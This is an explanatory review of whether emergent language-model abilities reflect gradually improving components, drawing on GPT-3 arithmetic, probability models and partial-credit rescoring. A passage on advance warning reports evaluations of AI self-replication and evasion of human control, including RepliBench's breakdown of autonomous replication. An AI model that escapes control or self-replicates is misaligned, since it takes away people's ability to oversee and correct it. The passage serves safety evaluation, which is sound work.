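# Whether AI capabilities that appear suddenly end to end rise gradually in their components

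## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly improve gradually as developers make them bigger and train them on more text. But on some tests, small and medium-sized models both score close to zero, while a large one gets most of the test right. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent, and they disagree about whether the jump reflects a sudden change in the model or the way the test measures it. One explanation is that the test requires many smaller skills at once, and that measuring those skills separately would have shown them improving steadily well before the jump.

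Three-digit addition is the usual example. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, took it from GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models that differ in their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Every model below 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. The original results, which Brown and colleagues published in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), bear this out. They also include the same models' scores on two-digit addition, again with fifty solved examples in the prompt:

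| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that most later work uses, calling an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability. A skill that rose gradually from 0% to 80% as models grew a thousandfold would satisfy it. But Wei and colleagues clearly mean both. They describe scores that stay near random guessing up to some threshold of scale and then rise well above chance, and say that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from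 the smaller models.

Sharpness and unpredictability are different properties. A rise is sharper when a score goes from near its floor to high over a narrower range of scale, training or time. Unpredictability depends on what an observer could have known beforehand. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, and many slow processes change in ways no one expected, so evidence against one property isn't evidence against the other. The word "emergence" alone implies neither, since it covers any appearance of an ability that was absent at lower scale or earlier in training.

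An ability can also be called emergent while the model is still bad at it. Wei and colleagues date the emergence of three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 to the 13-billion-parameter model, and Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes that model as suddenly able to add, but it got about eleven in twelve sums wrong. Its score had only begun to rise from near zero, and competence came at some larger size.

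Some researchers want a stricter definition of emergence. In their survey of competing usages, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favour a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who ask for evidence that the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description now predicts its behaviour. Under that definition, an abrupt benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, so the addition scores alone can't show whether the ability is emergent.

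### The component argument

A composite task is one that a model can do only by combining two or more components, meaning parts that a tester can score separately. For such tasks the argument runs:

1. An end-to-end test, which counts only the completion of the whole task as success, needs several components at once.
2. Each component improves gradually as models grow or train for longer.
3. The test gives no credit until all the components are in place.
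4. So the component scores rise first, while the end-to-end score sits near zero, and then the end-to-end score jumps.

Wei and colleagues made a version of this claim in 2022, when they warned that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", though they thought this explanation incomplete, for reasons discussed below. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, by Arora and Goyal (2023), gives a theoretical version in which a model that is reasonably good at single skills becomes similarly good at pairs of skills after a tenfold increase in scale, and at groups of four after another tenfold increase. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) concludes that a complicated task can show an emergent gain while its basic skills improve linearly.

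If a task succeeds only when every part does, the whole cannot succeed more often than its bottleneck, the component whose low success rate limits the rest. This is nearly true by definition. That the parts improve gradually is a factual claim that could be false, and a late, fast rise in the whole doesn't require it. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa et al., 2023) studies image-generating models and assumes that a model can learn a composite ability only once it has learned all the atomic abilities under it. In the paper's toy model, each atomic ability is either learned or not, and an unlearned one has a fixed chance of being learned at each moment. The composite ability still arrives late and fast, even though no atomic ability improves gradually in any single run.

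The argument claims only that an all-or-nothing test is a poor way to detect early signs of a capability. It doesn't imply that using such a test is a mistake. CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

### Four things that people call components

The most literal component is a token of the answer. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word fragment or a few digits. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford argued that emergent abilities are a mirage. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for getting some digits of a sum right, the sudden jump in its scores became a gradual rise.

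A component can also be a step of the task. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents (models that use software tools over many rounds) can replicate published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. It has 39 cases with a pass-or-fail outcome and also divides the work into three stages with 3,128 milestones that earn partial credit.

Components can also be prerequisite skills, which a tester can examine outside the task. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, built 38 composite tasks by chaining simple ones. In one, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming a gerund and writing in capitals. They also tested each of these two skills on its own.

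Finally, some researchers use "component" to mean a mechanism inside the network. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models handle each digit position of a sum along a separate internal pathway. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) uses probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to detect whether a sum involves a carry in a given decimal place and to identify single digits of the result.

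These are easy to confuse, but the difference matters. In the set-up that *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) describes, Meta's Llama 3 encodes every whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, so its answer to a sum like 412 + 305 has no separate digits to score. Yet the same model contains the digit pathways described in *Modular Arithmetic*. A tester could still record the probability that Llama 3 assigns to the correct number. That metric is continuous, meaning it gives credit by degrees, but it scores the whole answer and not any component of it.

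### Three axes on which a jump can appear

Whether a rise looks sudden depends on what the chart's horizontal axis measures. Ganguli et al. and Wei et al. plot scores against the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. Liu et al. follow individual models through training by testing checkpoints, which are saved states of the network. Policy discussions tend to use release date, comparing what last year's models could do with what this year's can.

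The same results can look sharp on one axis and smooth on another. All eight sizes of GPT-3 appeared in the same paper, so the climb from under 1% to 80% is a vertical line when plotted against release date. Plotted against size, it stretches over a 26-fold increase in parameters, with no model between 13 and 175 billion to show the shape of the curve in that range. The scale of the size axis also changes the shape. Charts of this kind usually give every tenfold increase the same width, which produces a long flat floor and a late upturn, the "hockey stick" that Ganguli and colleagues describe. On a linear axis, the floor shrinks to the first 4% of the chart and most of the rest is a ramp.

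The size at which models acquire an ability also changes over time. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gets about 99% of three-digit additions right (on problems with sums between 200 and 999). It is less than two-thirds the size of the GPT-3 model that scored 8%, so a chart of score against size that mixed the two generations would show no threshold. The models differ in their data, training and number encoding, and we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the improvement. Wei and colleagues expected something like this, writing that the scale at which an ability first appears is "not an immutable property of the ability".

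Whether an ability seems to appear suddenly during training depends a lot on how often the model is tested. Liu and colleagues tested about twenty checkpoints per model over as much as a trillion tokens of training text. At that spacing, an ability that took ten billion tokens to form would look like a single step, while more frequent checkpoints would show a gradual rise. Averaging across runs can also hide jumps. Berti and colleagues describe evidence of jumps in single training runs alongside gradual curves for the population of runs.

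Pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is another candidate axis. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plot scores against it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed alike if they shared a training corpus, tokenisation and architecture. On certain tasks the ability appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous metrics, which is evidence against attributing every jump to the scoring.

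### Precedence, gradualness and forecastability

The conclusion of the component argument combines three claims that need separate evidence. Precedence means that the components appear before the whole capability. Gradualness means that they improve smoothly. Forecastability means that an observer can use their improvement to predict when the whole capability will appear.

GPT-3's addition scores show that precedence, gradualness and forecastability need not occur together. Two-digit addition can stand in here for a component of three-digit addition, though strictly it is an easier related task. Its score was higher than the three-digit score at all eight model sizes, so precedence holds. Gradualness looks doubtful, because the two-digit score rose only from 2% to 12% across the six smallest models, then jumped to 55.5% with a single doubling in size. Forecastability was limited too, since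 someone who had only the results up to 6.7 billion parameters would have known that two-digit addition had begun to improve, but would have had little basis for saying whether three-digit addition needed a model twice as large or a hundred times as large.

Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they test the relative order in which skills emerge, not how sharply they emerge. A skill counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold, whether the rise was sudden or gradual. The hypothesis is that a component emerges *no later than* the composite, so a tie counts in its favour. Exceptions are possible because the tasks are designed so that the composite depends on its components, but the model may not learn it that way. For example, a network might learn to write "RUNNING" without producing "running" as an intermediate step.

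Critics of the mirage argument have pressed hardest on forecasting. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford work doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. CSET adds that researchers devised the smooth metrics only after seeing the jumps. The way to decompose addition is obvious in hindsight, but nobody has an obvious list of continuous quantities to track for a question such as whether a model gives significant help in planning a biological attack.

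### How the argument could fail

The components might themselves improve suddenly. Wei and colleagues called partial credit an incomplete explanation because it doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise above chance. They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where the model picks one option and there is no long answer to credit in part. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. If they are right, measuring components may reveal a jump earlier, but the jump will still come as a surprise.

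A model might also have all the components but be unable to combine them. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movement. The skills were first tested separately from prepared starting positions: opening a door worked in 7 of 7 trials, placing an object on a surface in 6 of 6, picking one up in 28 of 29, placing one inside something in 11 of 13, and moving to a location in 27 of 35. If those rates carried over, a task that used each skill once would succeed about 63% of the time, but success on whole tasks could be near zero. Each skill had to start from wherever the last one had left things, with the gripper shifted, an object out of place or the camera at an odd angle. Some of the gap may come from scoring, since the isolated trials were judged more flexibly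 than the full task, which had to meet a strict formal condition. But the same trained policies ran in both. They lacked the ability to hand over from one skill to the next, which a list of the separate skills would not include.

### Why it matters for advance warning

Ganguli and colleagues warned that a harmful ability could be absent from every smaller model and appear in a larger one before anyone had thought to prepare for it. If the ability's components come first and rise gradually, people can track them before the full ability appears. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, recommends an early-warning system that tracks "precursory capabilities", arranged by how close they are to a catastrophic one. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests for prerequisites of evading human control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts success on its self-replication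 evaluations at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

How much warning a curve like that gives depends on forecastability, and *RepliBench* shows why forecasting is difficult. It breaks autonomous replication into four domains and 86 individual tasks. The five frontier models tested succeeded on many of the components and were improving fast, yet the researchers judged that they posed no credible threat because they still struggled with things like identity checks and robust long-term deployment. A rising average over the 86 tasks would not by itself be enough to predict when models will overcome those bottlenecks.

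Gradual progress in underlying skills may still feel sudden to the people it affects. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, argues that the coding skill of language models rose slowly for years while their usefulness jumped within nine months, between Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. This claim about usefulness rests on the writer's own judgement rather than a measurement. The post also argues that dangerous capabilities could jump in the same way. The think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, expects most capabilities to arrive less dramatically than hacking has, because hacking operations take place entirely online and training favours skills whose results are easy to check.

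## What probability theory and models of learning predict

### The product rule

Suppose a task has n steps, and a failure at any of them ruins the whole attempt. If a model gets through each step 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 attempts about 900 survive the first step, 810 the second and 729 the third. After 32 steps about 34 remain. In general, if the steps have success rates s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability P of completing the task is their product:

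P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

When every step has the same rate s, this becomes s^n. For a task of 32 steps it gives:

| Step success rate | Step failure rate | Whole-task success | Attempts per success, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.08% | 1,262 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 3.4% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 19% | 5.2 |
| 0.98 | 2% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 72.5% | 1.4 |

A single rate for all 32 steps is a simplification, since a model may fail more often late in a task than early. The product is exact even if the rates differ and the steps aren't independent, as long as each step success rate s is the probability of completing that step given success at all the earlier ones. A tester who scores each component separately and multiplies the results is assuming that the steps are independent.

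### The ceiling effect

Most of the rise in whole-task success comes after the step scores seem to have stopped improving. Whole-task success rises by about 3 percentage points as the step success rate goes from 0.80 to 0.90, and by 53 points as it goes from 0.95 to 0.99. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, the step rate looks nearly flat over that second range.

The same progress is easy to see in the failure rate per step, which falls twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom. When this rate, ε, is small, the success rate on a task of n steps is approximately e^(−nε), where nε is the expected number of failures if the attempt continues after each one. Success reaches 50% when nε falls to about 0.7, which means a failure rate of about 2% per step for 32 steps and 0.2% for 320.

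This approximation also shows how much suddenness the product rule can explain. For whole-task success to rise from 10% to 90%, nε has to fall from 2.3 to 0.105, a factor of about 22, however many steps there are. Success on a longer task therefore starts to rise later, but the rise is no sharper on a logarithmic scale. If making a model ten times bigger halved its failure rate per step, going from 10% to 90% would take about four and a half tenfold increases in size, which is too gradual to call a jump. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to size, a 22-fold increase would be enough. Multiplication therefore explains why whole-task success lags behind success on individual steps, but a sharp rise also requires the failure rate per step to fall fast.

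### Progress hidden in the end-to-end score

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sₙ

If each component improves smoothly, so does log P. In the table, the natural log of P takes the values −7.1, −3.4, −1.6, −0.6 and −0.3, with no jump. In principle, a tester could detect early progress from the end-to-end test alone.

Much of what looks like a flat floor in test scores comes from tests with too few attempts to measure small probabilities. A model that completes each step with probability 0.80 has a 92% chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 tasks. A model at 0.85 has a true success rate seven times higher, about 0.55%, but its most likely score is still zero. With 10,000 attempts, the two models would get about 8 and 55 successes, a clear difference.

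More attempts do not help if the model cannot do one component at all, because the probability of end-to-end success, P, is then exactly zero and stays there however much the other components improve. Guessing also hides small improvements. On questions with four options, a model with no skill scores about 25%, and a rise in real ability from 0.08% to 0.55% is too small to distinguish from random variation around that figure.

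GPT-3's three-digit addition scores show that the logarithm of a real score doesn't always rise smoothly with model size. It rose only from −4.9 to −4.7 between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, then to −2.5 with the next doubling in size. The components of addition may have begun to improve much faster at that point, or the scores below 1% may have come mostly from lucky guesses and contained little information about the components. Both explanations are consistent with the end-to-end scores.

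### When failures overlap

Failures often have a common cause. A model that misreads an instruction may get every later part of the task wrong, while on an easy version of the same task it may get everything right. Without independence, the separate component scores give only a range for whole-task success:

max(0, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A task's success rate can be no higher than that of its least reliable component, provided the model needs every component. An agent that can redo a failed step or find a way around it may exceed this limit. The task's success rate is lowest when no two components ever fail on the same attempt, which makes its failure rate the sum of theirs.

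If a task requires ten components that each succeed on 90% of attempts, the whole task succeeds on 35% of attempts when the components fail independently, 90% when they all fail on the same attempts, and 0% when each fails on a different tenth of attempts. Ten scores of 90% are therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 90% on the full task, and narrowing that range requires knowing which attempts each component failed on. The range shrinks as the components approach 100%. If each succeeds on 99% of attempts, the whole task must succeed on between 90% and 99%.

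Overlapping failures also change the shape of the curve. If all ten components fail on the same attempts, whole-task success equals component success at every stage, so it rises just as gradually and no later. The long period of near-zero success that the product rule predicts depends on failures being scattered across attempts. Testers who multiply separate component scores will tend to underestimate the whole-task success of a model whose failures cluster on hard tasks.

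The limits can also show when overlap alone doesn't explain a result. For the robot skills described earlier, the product of the separate success rates was 63%, and the lower limit is 58%. No pattern of overlapping failures could bring the success rate on such a task close to zero, so where that happened, poor handovers or stricter scoring must be responsible. There were few trials, but bad luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

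### One late component is enough

A task that requires every component can't succeed more often than its weakest component, so a sudden improvement in one component can make whole-task success jump even if the others improved gradually. Suppose nine components each succeed 98% of the time, and a tenth goes from 2% to 95% between one model and the next. If the components are independent, whole-task success goes from under 2% to 79%. The jump remains when whole-task success is plotted on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of the tenth component's success rate also jumps.

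The average of the ten component scores goes from 88% to 98%, so a tester watching that average would have seen a model that was almost capable of the task before the jump and slightly better after it. The lowest score is more informative, but it also gives no warning if the bottleneck improves all at once. If the component that improved suddenly had done so while the other nine were still at 30%, the end-to-end score would have stayed near zero. In the image-generation experiment in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, the model learned colour last, and this held back the rest.

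### Abilities learned at random moments

The product rule describes a model at one moment and leaves open how its components improve. The toy model in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* fills that gap. Let p be the chance of learning a missing ability at each time step, independently of the rest, and suppose that the network never forgets one. The chance that it still lacks a particular ability after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has all n abilities a task needs is

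P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

Setting P to a target P* and solving for time gives t* = log(1 − P*^(1/n)) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole step. With p at 1%, the model has an even chance of having learned one given ability after 69 steps, all of ten after about 269, and all of a hundred after about 495. The number of steps grows only logarithmically with the number of abilities, so the paper concludes that a model that keeps training will at some point gain a great many combinations in a short time.

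The paper describes the learning curves for larger combinations as much sharper, which is true relative to how long they take to begin rising. The probability of having one ability climbs from 10% to 90% between about steps 10 and 229, a 22-fold increase in training time. For ten abilities, the same climb runs from about step 157 to step 454, less than a threefold increase. But the climb takes 296 steps for ten abilities and 219 for one, so on a linear time axis the combination rises slightly more slowly than its parts. The combination stands out on that axis because it stays near zero for a long time first.

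These curves describe the average over many training runs. In any one run, the composite ability appears when the model learns the last missing ability. Counting the abilities already learned gives advance notice but a poor forecast of the timing. Suppose the model has learned nine of the ten. The wait for the last one averages 100 steps, with a 90% chance of falling between about 5 and 300. Until the model learns the missing ability, its chance of doing so is the same at every step, so a long wait doesn't mean that the end is near. The forecast is this poor even when the observer knows the full list of components, their learning rates and the rule that combines them.

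The toy model's assumptions all make the composite ability easier to reach. Real skills may depend on one another, and some are much rarer in training data than others. The model also assumes that a network with all the component abilities can combine them.

### Combinations of skills and the training loss

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* avoids describing the learning process at all. Arora and Goyal start from a well-established pattern, that a language model's loss falls predictably as the model and its training data grow, and ask what the fall implies about skills. They consider only the excess loss, the part above the unpredictability that language would have even for a perfect model. The derivation goes as follows:

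1. Each piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a large set. Multiple-choice questions about the text test whether a model understands it.
2. The average loss on those questions closely tracks the model's excess loss, which is δ. The model then makes serious mistakes on at most a fraction 2δ of the texts.
3. The mistakes could fall on any texts, so they might all concentrate on a few skills. But the skills are distributed at random and the texts far outnumber them, which limits how much concentration is possible. Most skills therefore get little more than their fair share of the mistakes.
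4. Now join texts together in groups of k′. A joined text contains a mistake up to k′ times as often as a single one. It also uses k′ times as many skills, which one can regard as k random groups of k′ skills each.
5. If the excess loss falls from δ to δ/k′, the fraction of joined texts with mistakes returns to its original limit. The guarantee that once held for single skills now holds for groups of k′.

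Steps 4 and 5 add failure rates in the same way as the lower limit on joint success. For a combination of k′ parts to be as reliable as one part used to be, the model's error rate on each part has to fall by a factor of k′.

By the scaling figures Arora and Goyal use, ten times more parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss, so each such increase doubles the size of the groups of skills a model is competent in. In their illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent in single skills, and a larger one trained on 10 trillion is competent in most groups of eight. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10^32 ordered groups of eight, so the larger model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

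This guarantee is a lower bound, and real models may do better. It holds for most skills and most groups of skills but doesn't identify which ones, so it can't show whether a model has a particular combination. The proof counts a mistake on a text as a failure of every skill the text requires, even if only one failed. The guarantee also applies only to text like the training data. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text such as mathematics or news, but their theory can't predict how quickly the loss falls within each.

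As the loss declines, larger combinations of skills become reliable one after another, so progress is gradual. Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is a better name for what happens on most tasks. In their account, the parts and the whole both improve smoothly.

### Thresholds in networks of skills

In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) object that a theory of this kind has no phase transition, a critical point at which behaviour changes abruptly, and they propose a model that has one. In their model, a network learns concepts from text and skills from concepts. Two skills become linked once the network has seen them together often enough, through enough different pairs of concepts, and has the prerequisites for both. They also assume that a network that can combine skill A with B and B with C can combine A with C,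 even if it never saw A and C together.

Whether a network can combine a set of skills then depends on whether paths of links connect them. The mathematics of random graphs, which are collections of points joined at random, gives a sharp answer for large numbers of points. While the average point has fewer than one link, the graph consists of small separate clusters. Above one link per point, a giant cluster forms that contains a sizeable share of the whole graph. If c is the average number of links and γ the share of points in the giant cluster, then γ = 1 − e^(−cγ). A task that needs m skills succeeds with probability at least γ^m, the chance that all of them lie in the giant cluster. Solving the equation for a task of five skills gives:

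| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant cluster | Guaranteed success on a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

The links accumulate steadily, and nothing special happens to any individual skill when the average passes one, but the giant cluster first appears at that point. Partial credit wouldn't remove this threshold, because it is a property of the network's abilities rather than the scoring. Success starts to climb at the threshold rather than leaping from zero to high, and how steep the climb looks depends on how quickly links accumulate as models grow.

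Nayak and Varshney also explain why real curves tend to be smoother than this. In their model, skills come in levels, each with its own threshold, and each level needs skills from the level below. A task that uses many neighbouring levels averages over many thresholds and improves gradually. A task whose skills cluster at a few widely separated levels improves in bursts with plateaus between them, so a plateau may mean another rise is coming. They show both patterns with 100 levels of 1,000 skills. But they chose the parameters for illustration, so the curves show what the model can produce and aren't evidence that language models work this way.

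Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tested a similar idea by training a small network. (In physics, percolation is the formation of a large connected cluster as links accumulate.) They invented a language with a grammar and rules about which properties go with which things, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language had 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes, and the training text included only some of the permitted pairings. To judge whether an unseen pairing was permitted, the network had to infer the classes. If a man and a lawyer share some properties, for instance, the lawyer can probably do other things that the man does.

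In a graph that links each thing to the properties seen with it, a large cluster should form once the number of links reaches about the square root of (things × properties). For one class in this language, with 90 things and 1,800 properties, that would be only about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. Because training supplies new links at a steady rate, the time before the network begins to generalise should grow in proportion to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it.

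Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this square-root pattern in the network's judgements about which descriptions fit which things. Before the transition, the network scored about 15%, no better than it could have done by memorising observed pairings. It later reached 30 to 35%, above the 20% they calculated as the most that memorisation could achieve at that stage. The transition was a change of slope, after which the score grew in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training data.

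The theory did less well on a composite task, in which the network had to put scrambled sentences back in order. This ability also appeared later when there were more properties, but the delay grew in proportion to the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties made the delay eight times as long. When the researchers doubled the number of things in the language, the exponent rose to close to 2. They have no explanation for either exponent. They could predict when one underlying structure would form, but not when the network would learn the task that depended on it, even in a small artificial language whose rules they had written.

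The network also learned some of the underlying structures abruptly. It learned to produce grammatical sentences within about 100 training iterations. Around iteration 1,000, its accuracy on the rules about which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose from almost zero to perfect, and its performance on the composite tasks jumped shortly afterwards.

### Sudden parts inside a smooth total

The component argument starts from smooth parts and ends with a sudden whole. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, go the other way, and explain how a smooth total could consist entirely of sudden parts. They make three assumptions:

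1. Predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
2. Models learn quanta in order of usefulness, and larger models get further down the same list.
3. The frequency with which text calls for a quantum follows a power law, so that the kth on the list comes up in proportion to 1/k^(1+α), for some positive number α.

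Suppose that learning a quantum reduces the loss by a fixed amount on the text that needs it, and that each piece of text needs only one. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it lacks. If the frequencies follow a power law, that sum shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows the smooth curve that researchers observe. Learning each quantum causes a sudden drop in loss, but on such a small share of the text that the average loss barely changes.

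Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to say whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the total loss declined smoothly. Because they designed the data to satisfy their assumptions, the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but not whether language models use it.

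"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports mixed evidence from language models. It compares the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models, an openly available family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss dropped at one particular size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. Perhaps most tokens draw on many quanta, the discrete units of knowledge or skill that the paper proposes, or perhaps learning is smooth. The paper calls its assumption that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest". Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

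If this model of learning is right, the training loss is almost useless as a warning of new abilities. The Pythia models' loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. At that rate, a language model could double the number of skills (quanta) it had learned while its excess loss fell by less than 6%.

A test of one ability depends on a few quanta instead of averaging over all of them. The ability appears suddenly if those quanta are close together on the list, and improves gradually if they are far apart and the test gives partial credit. An end-to-end test that needs all of them stays near zero until the model learns the rarest one. The theory also gives a reason to expect components to come first. If every passage that calls for a composite skill also calls for its components, the components must be at least as frequent, so the model learns them no later.

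In this model, even skills that appear suddenly can be forecast. In one version, a network learns a quantum once it has seen a fixed number of examples, so a skill that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data. Anyone who knew how often the training text required a skill could predict when the network would learn it. But nobody has a reliable way to measure those frequencies. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate them by grouping tokens that seemed to rely on the same parts of a small network. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where their theory predicted 1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

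Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives from it a formula for training that repeats a limited supply of text, reasoning that rereading text doesn't supply new rare skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a competing account of the order of learning. It also assumes discrete skills, but has the network learn them one after another, like dominoes falling. The quantization model predicts that loss falls more steeply with parameters than with training steps, and it usually underestimates the effect of training steps. The domino model predicts that loss falls equally steeply with both, which seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

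Quanta are also hard to identify. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that one can't tell from a jump in performance on a task whether one reusable computation arrived or several partial acquisitions happened together. A tester who finds a component that appears suddenly may therefore have found another composite.

### What theory leaves to measurement

In theory, a capability can improve gradually or suddenly whether its components improve gradually or suddenly. Gradual components produce a gradual whole if their failures coincide, and can produce a sudden one if their failures are scattered and error rates fall quickly. Sudden components produce a sudden whole if one is acquired after all the others, but a gradual score if the test averages over enough of them. Testers therefore have to measure which case applies to a given capability, and an average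 component score on a scale from 0 to 100% is a bad measure. They need the components' failure rates, with the weakest component's rate reported separately, and all components scored on the same attempts as the whole.

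## Benchmark results scored again with partial credit

The easiest way to check whether an all-or-nothing test hides gradual progress is to rescore models' existing answers with partial credit. Several groups did this between 2022 and 2024, and they disagreed mostly about which scoring methods are fair.

### Breakthrough tasks in BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers from 132 institutions built to test the limits of language models. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of them, reports that scores rose gradually and predictably with model size on tasks that relied on knowledge or memorisation. Breakthroughs came on tasks with multiple steps or components, and on tasks with brittle metrics, which can give a near miss no credit. Berti and colleagues list recognising figures of speech and identifying chemical elements among the tasks with the sharpest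 jumps.

This pattern fits the component argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that all-or-nothing scoring causes the jumps. Results on long addition scored by exact match can't separate the two explanations, because the task has several steps and the metric gives no partial credit.

The BIG-bench team also looked at cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model assigns little probability to the right answer. Wei and colleagues repeated this analysis on six of the breakthrough tasks and also found that the loss was already falling among small models whose scores were no better than chance. They added that this neither explains why the scores jump nor helps predict the model size at which they will.

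### Errors per token

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about scoring into a formula. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the answer falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows:

loss per token = (N/c)^(−a)

Here c and a are positive constants, and a larger a means faster improvement. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the right token, so p = e^(−loss). For an answer of L tokens, with errors independent of one another, the two ways of marking give:

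exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

Exact match scoring follows the product rule, with tokens as the components, so the score on a long answer stays near zero until p, the chance of getting each token right, is high. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls in proportion to each gain in p. A smooth improvement in p can therefore look like a jump under exact match, especially if the test has too few questions to measure low scores or if there are too few large models to show the steep part of the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors aren't independent and that the error rate varies from token to token, and they claim only that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

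In this formula, as with any product of steps, a longer answer makes the rise come later on a logarithmic size axis but no more steeply. The steepness depends on a. GPT-3's three-digit addition scores between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters imply that a is about 0.95, which means that doubling the model's size nearly halves its loss on the answer. The Pythia models' loss on general text fell by less than 6% per doubling. At that rate, going from 8% to 80% on addition would have taken a five-trillion-fold increase in size instead of a thirteenfold one. For exact match to jump, then, the loss on the answers must have fallen unusually fast as the model grew, and the formula doesn't explain why it did.

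### GPT-3's arithmetic, marked twice

In March 2023 OpenAI's public interface offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues gave them two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On that metric, performance improved smoothly with size.

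They also kept exact match and generated more test problems. All four models then scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is better evidence than the change of metric because it shows that exact match itself contained an early signal, which a small test had missed. But four models, with a 26-fold difference in size between the largest two, are too few to show the shape of the curve where most of the rise takes place.

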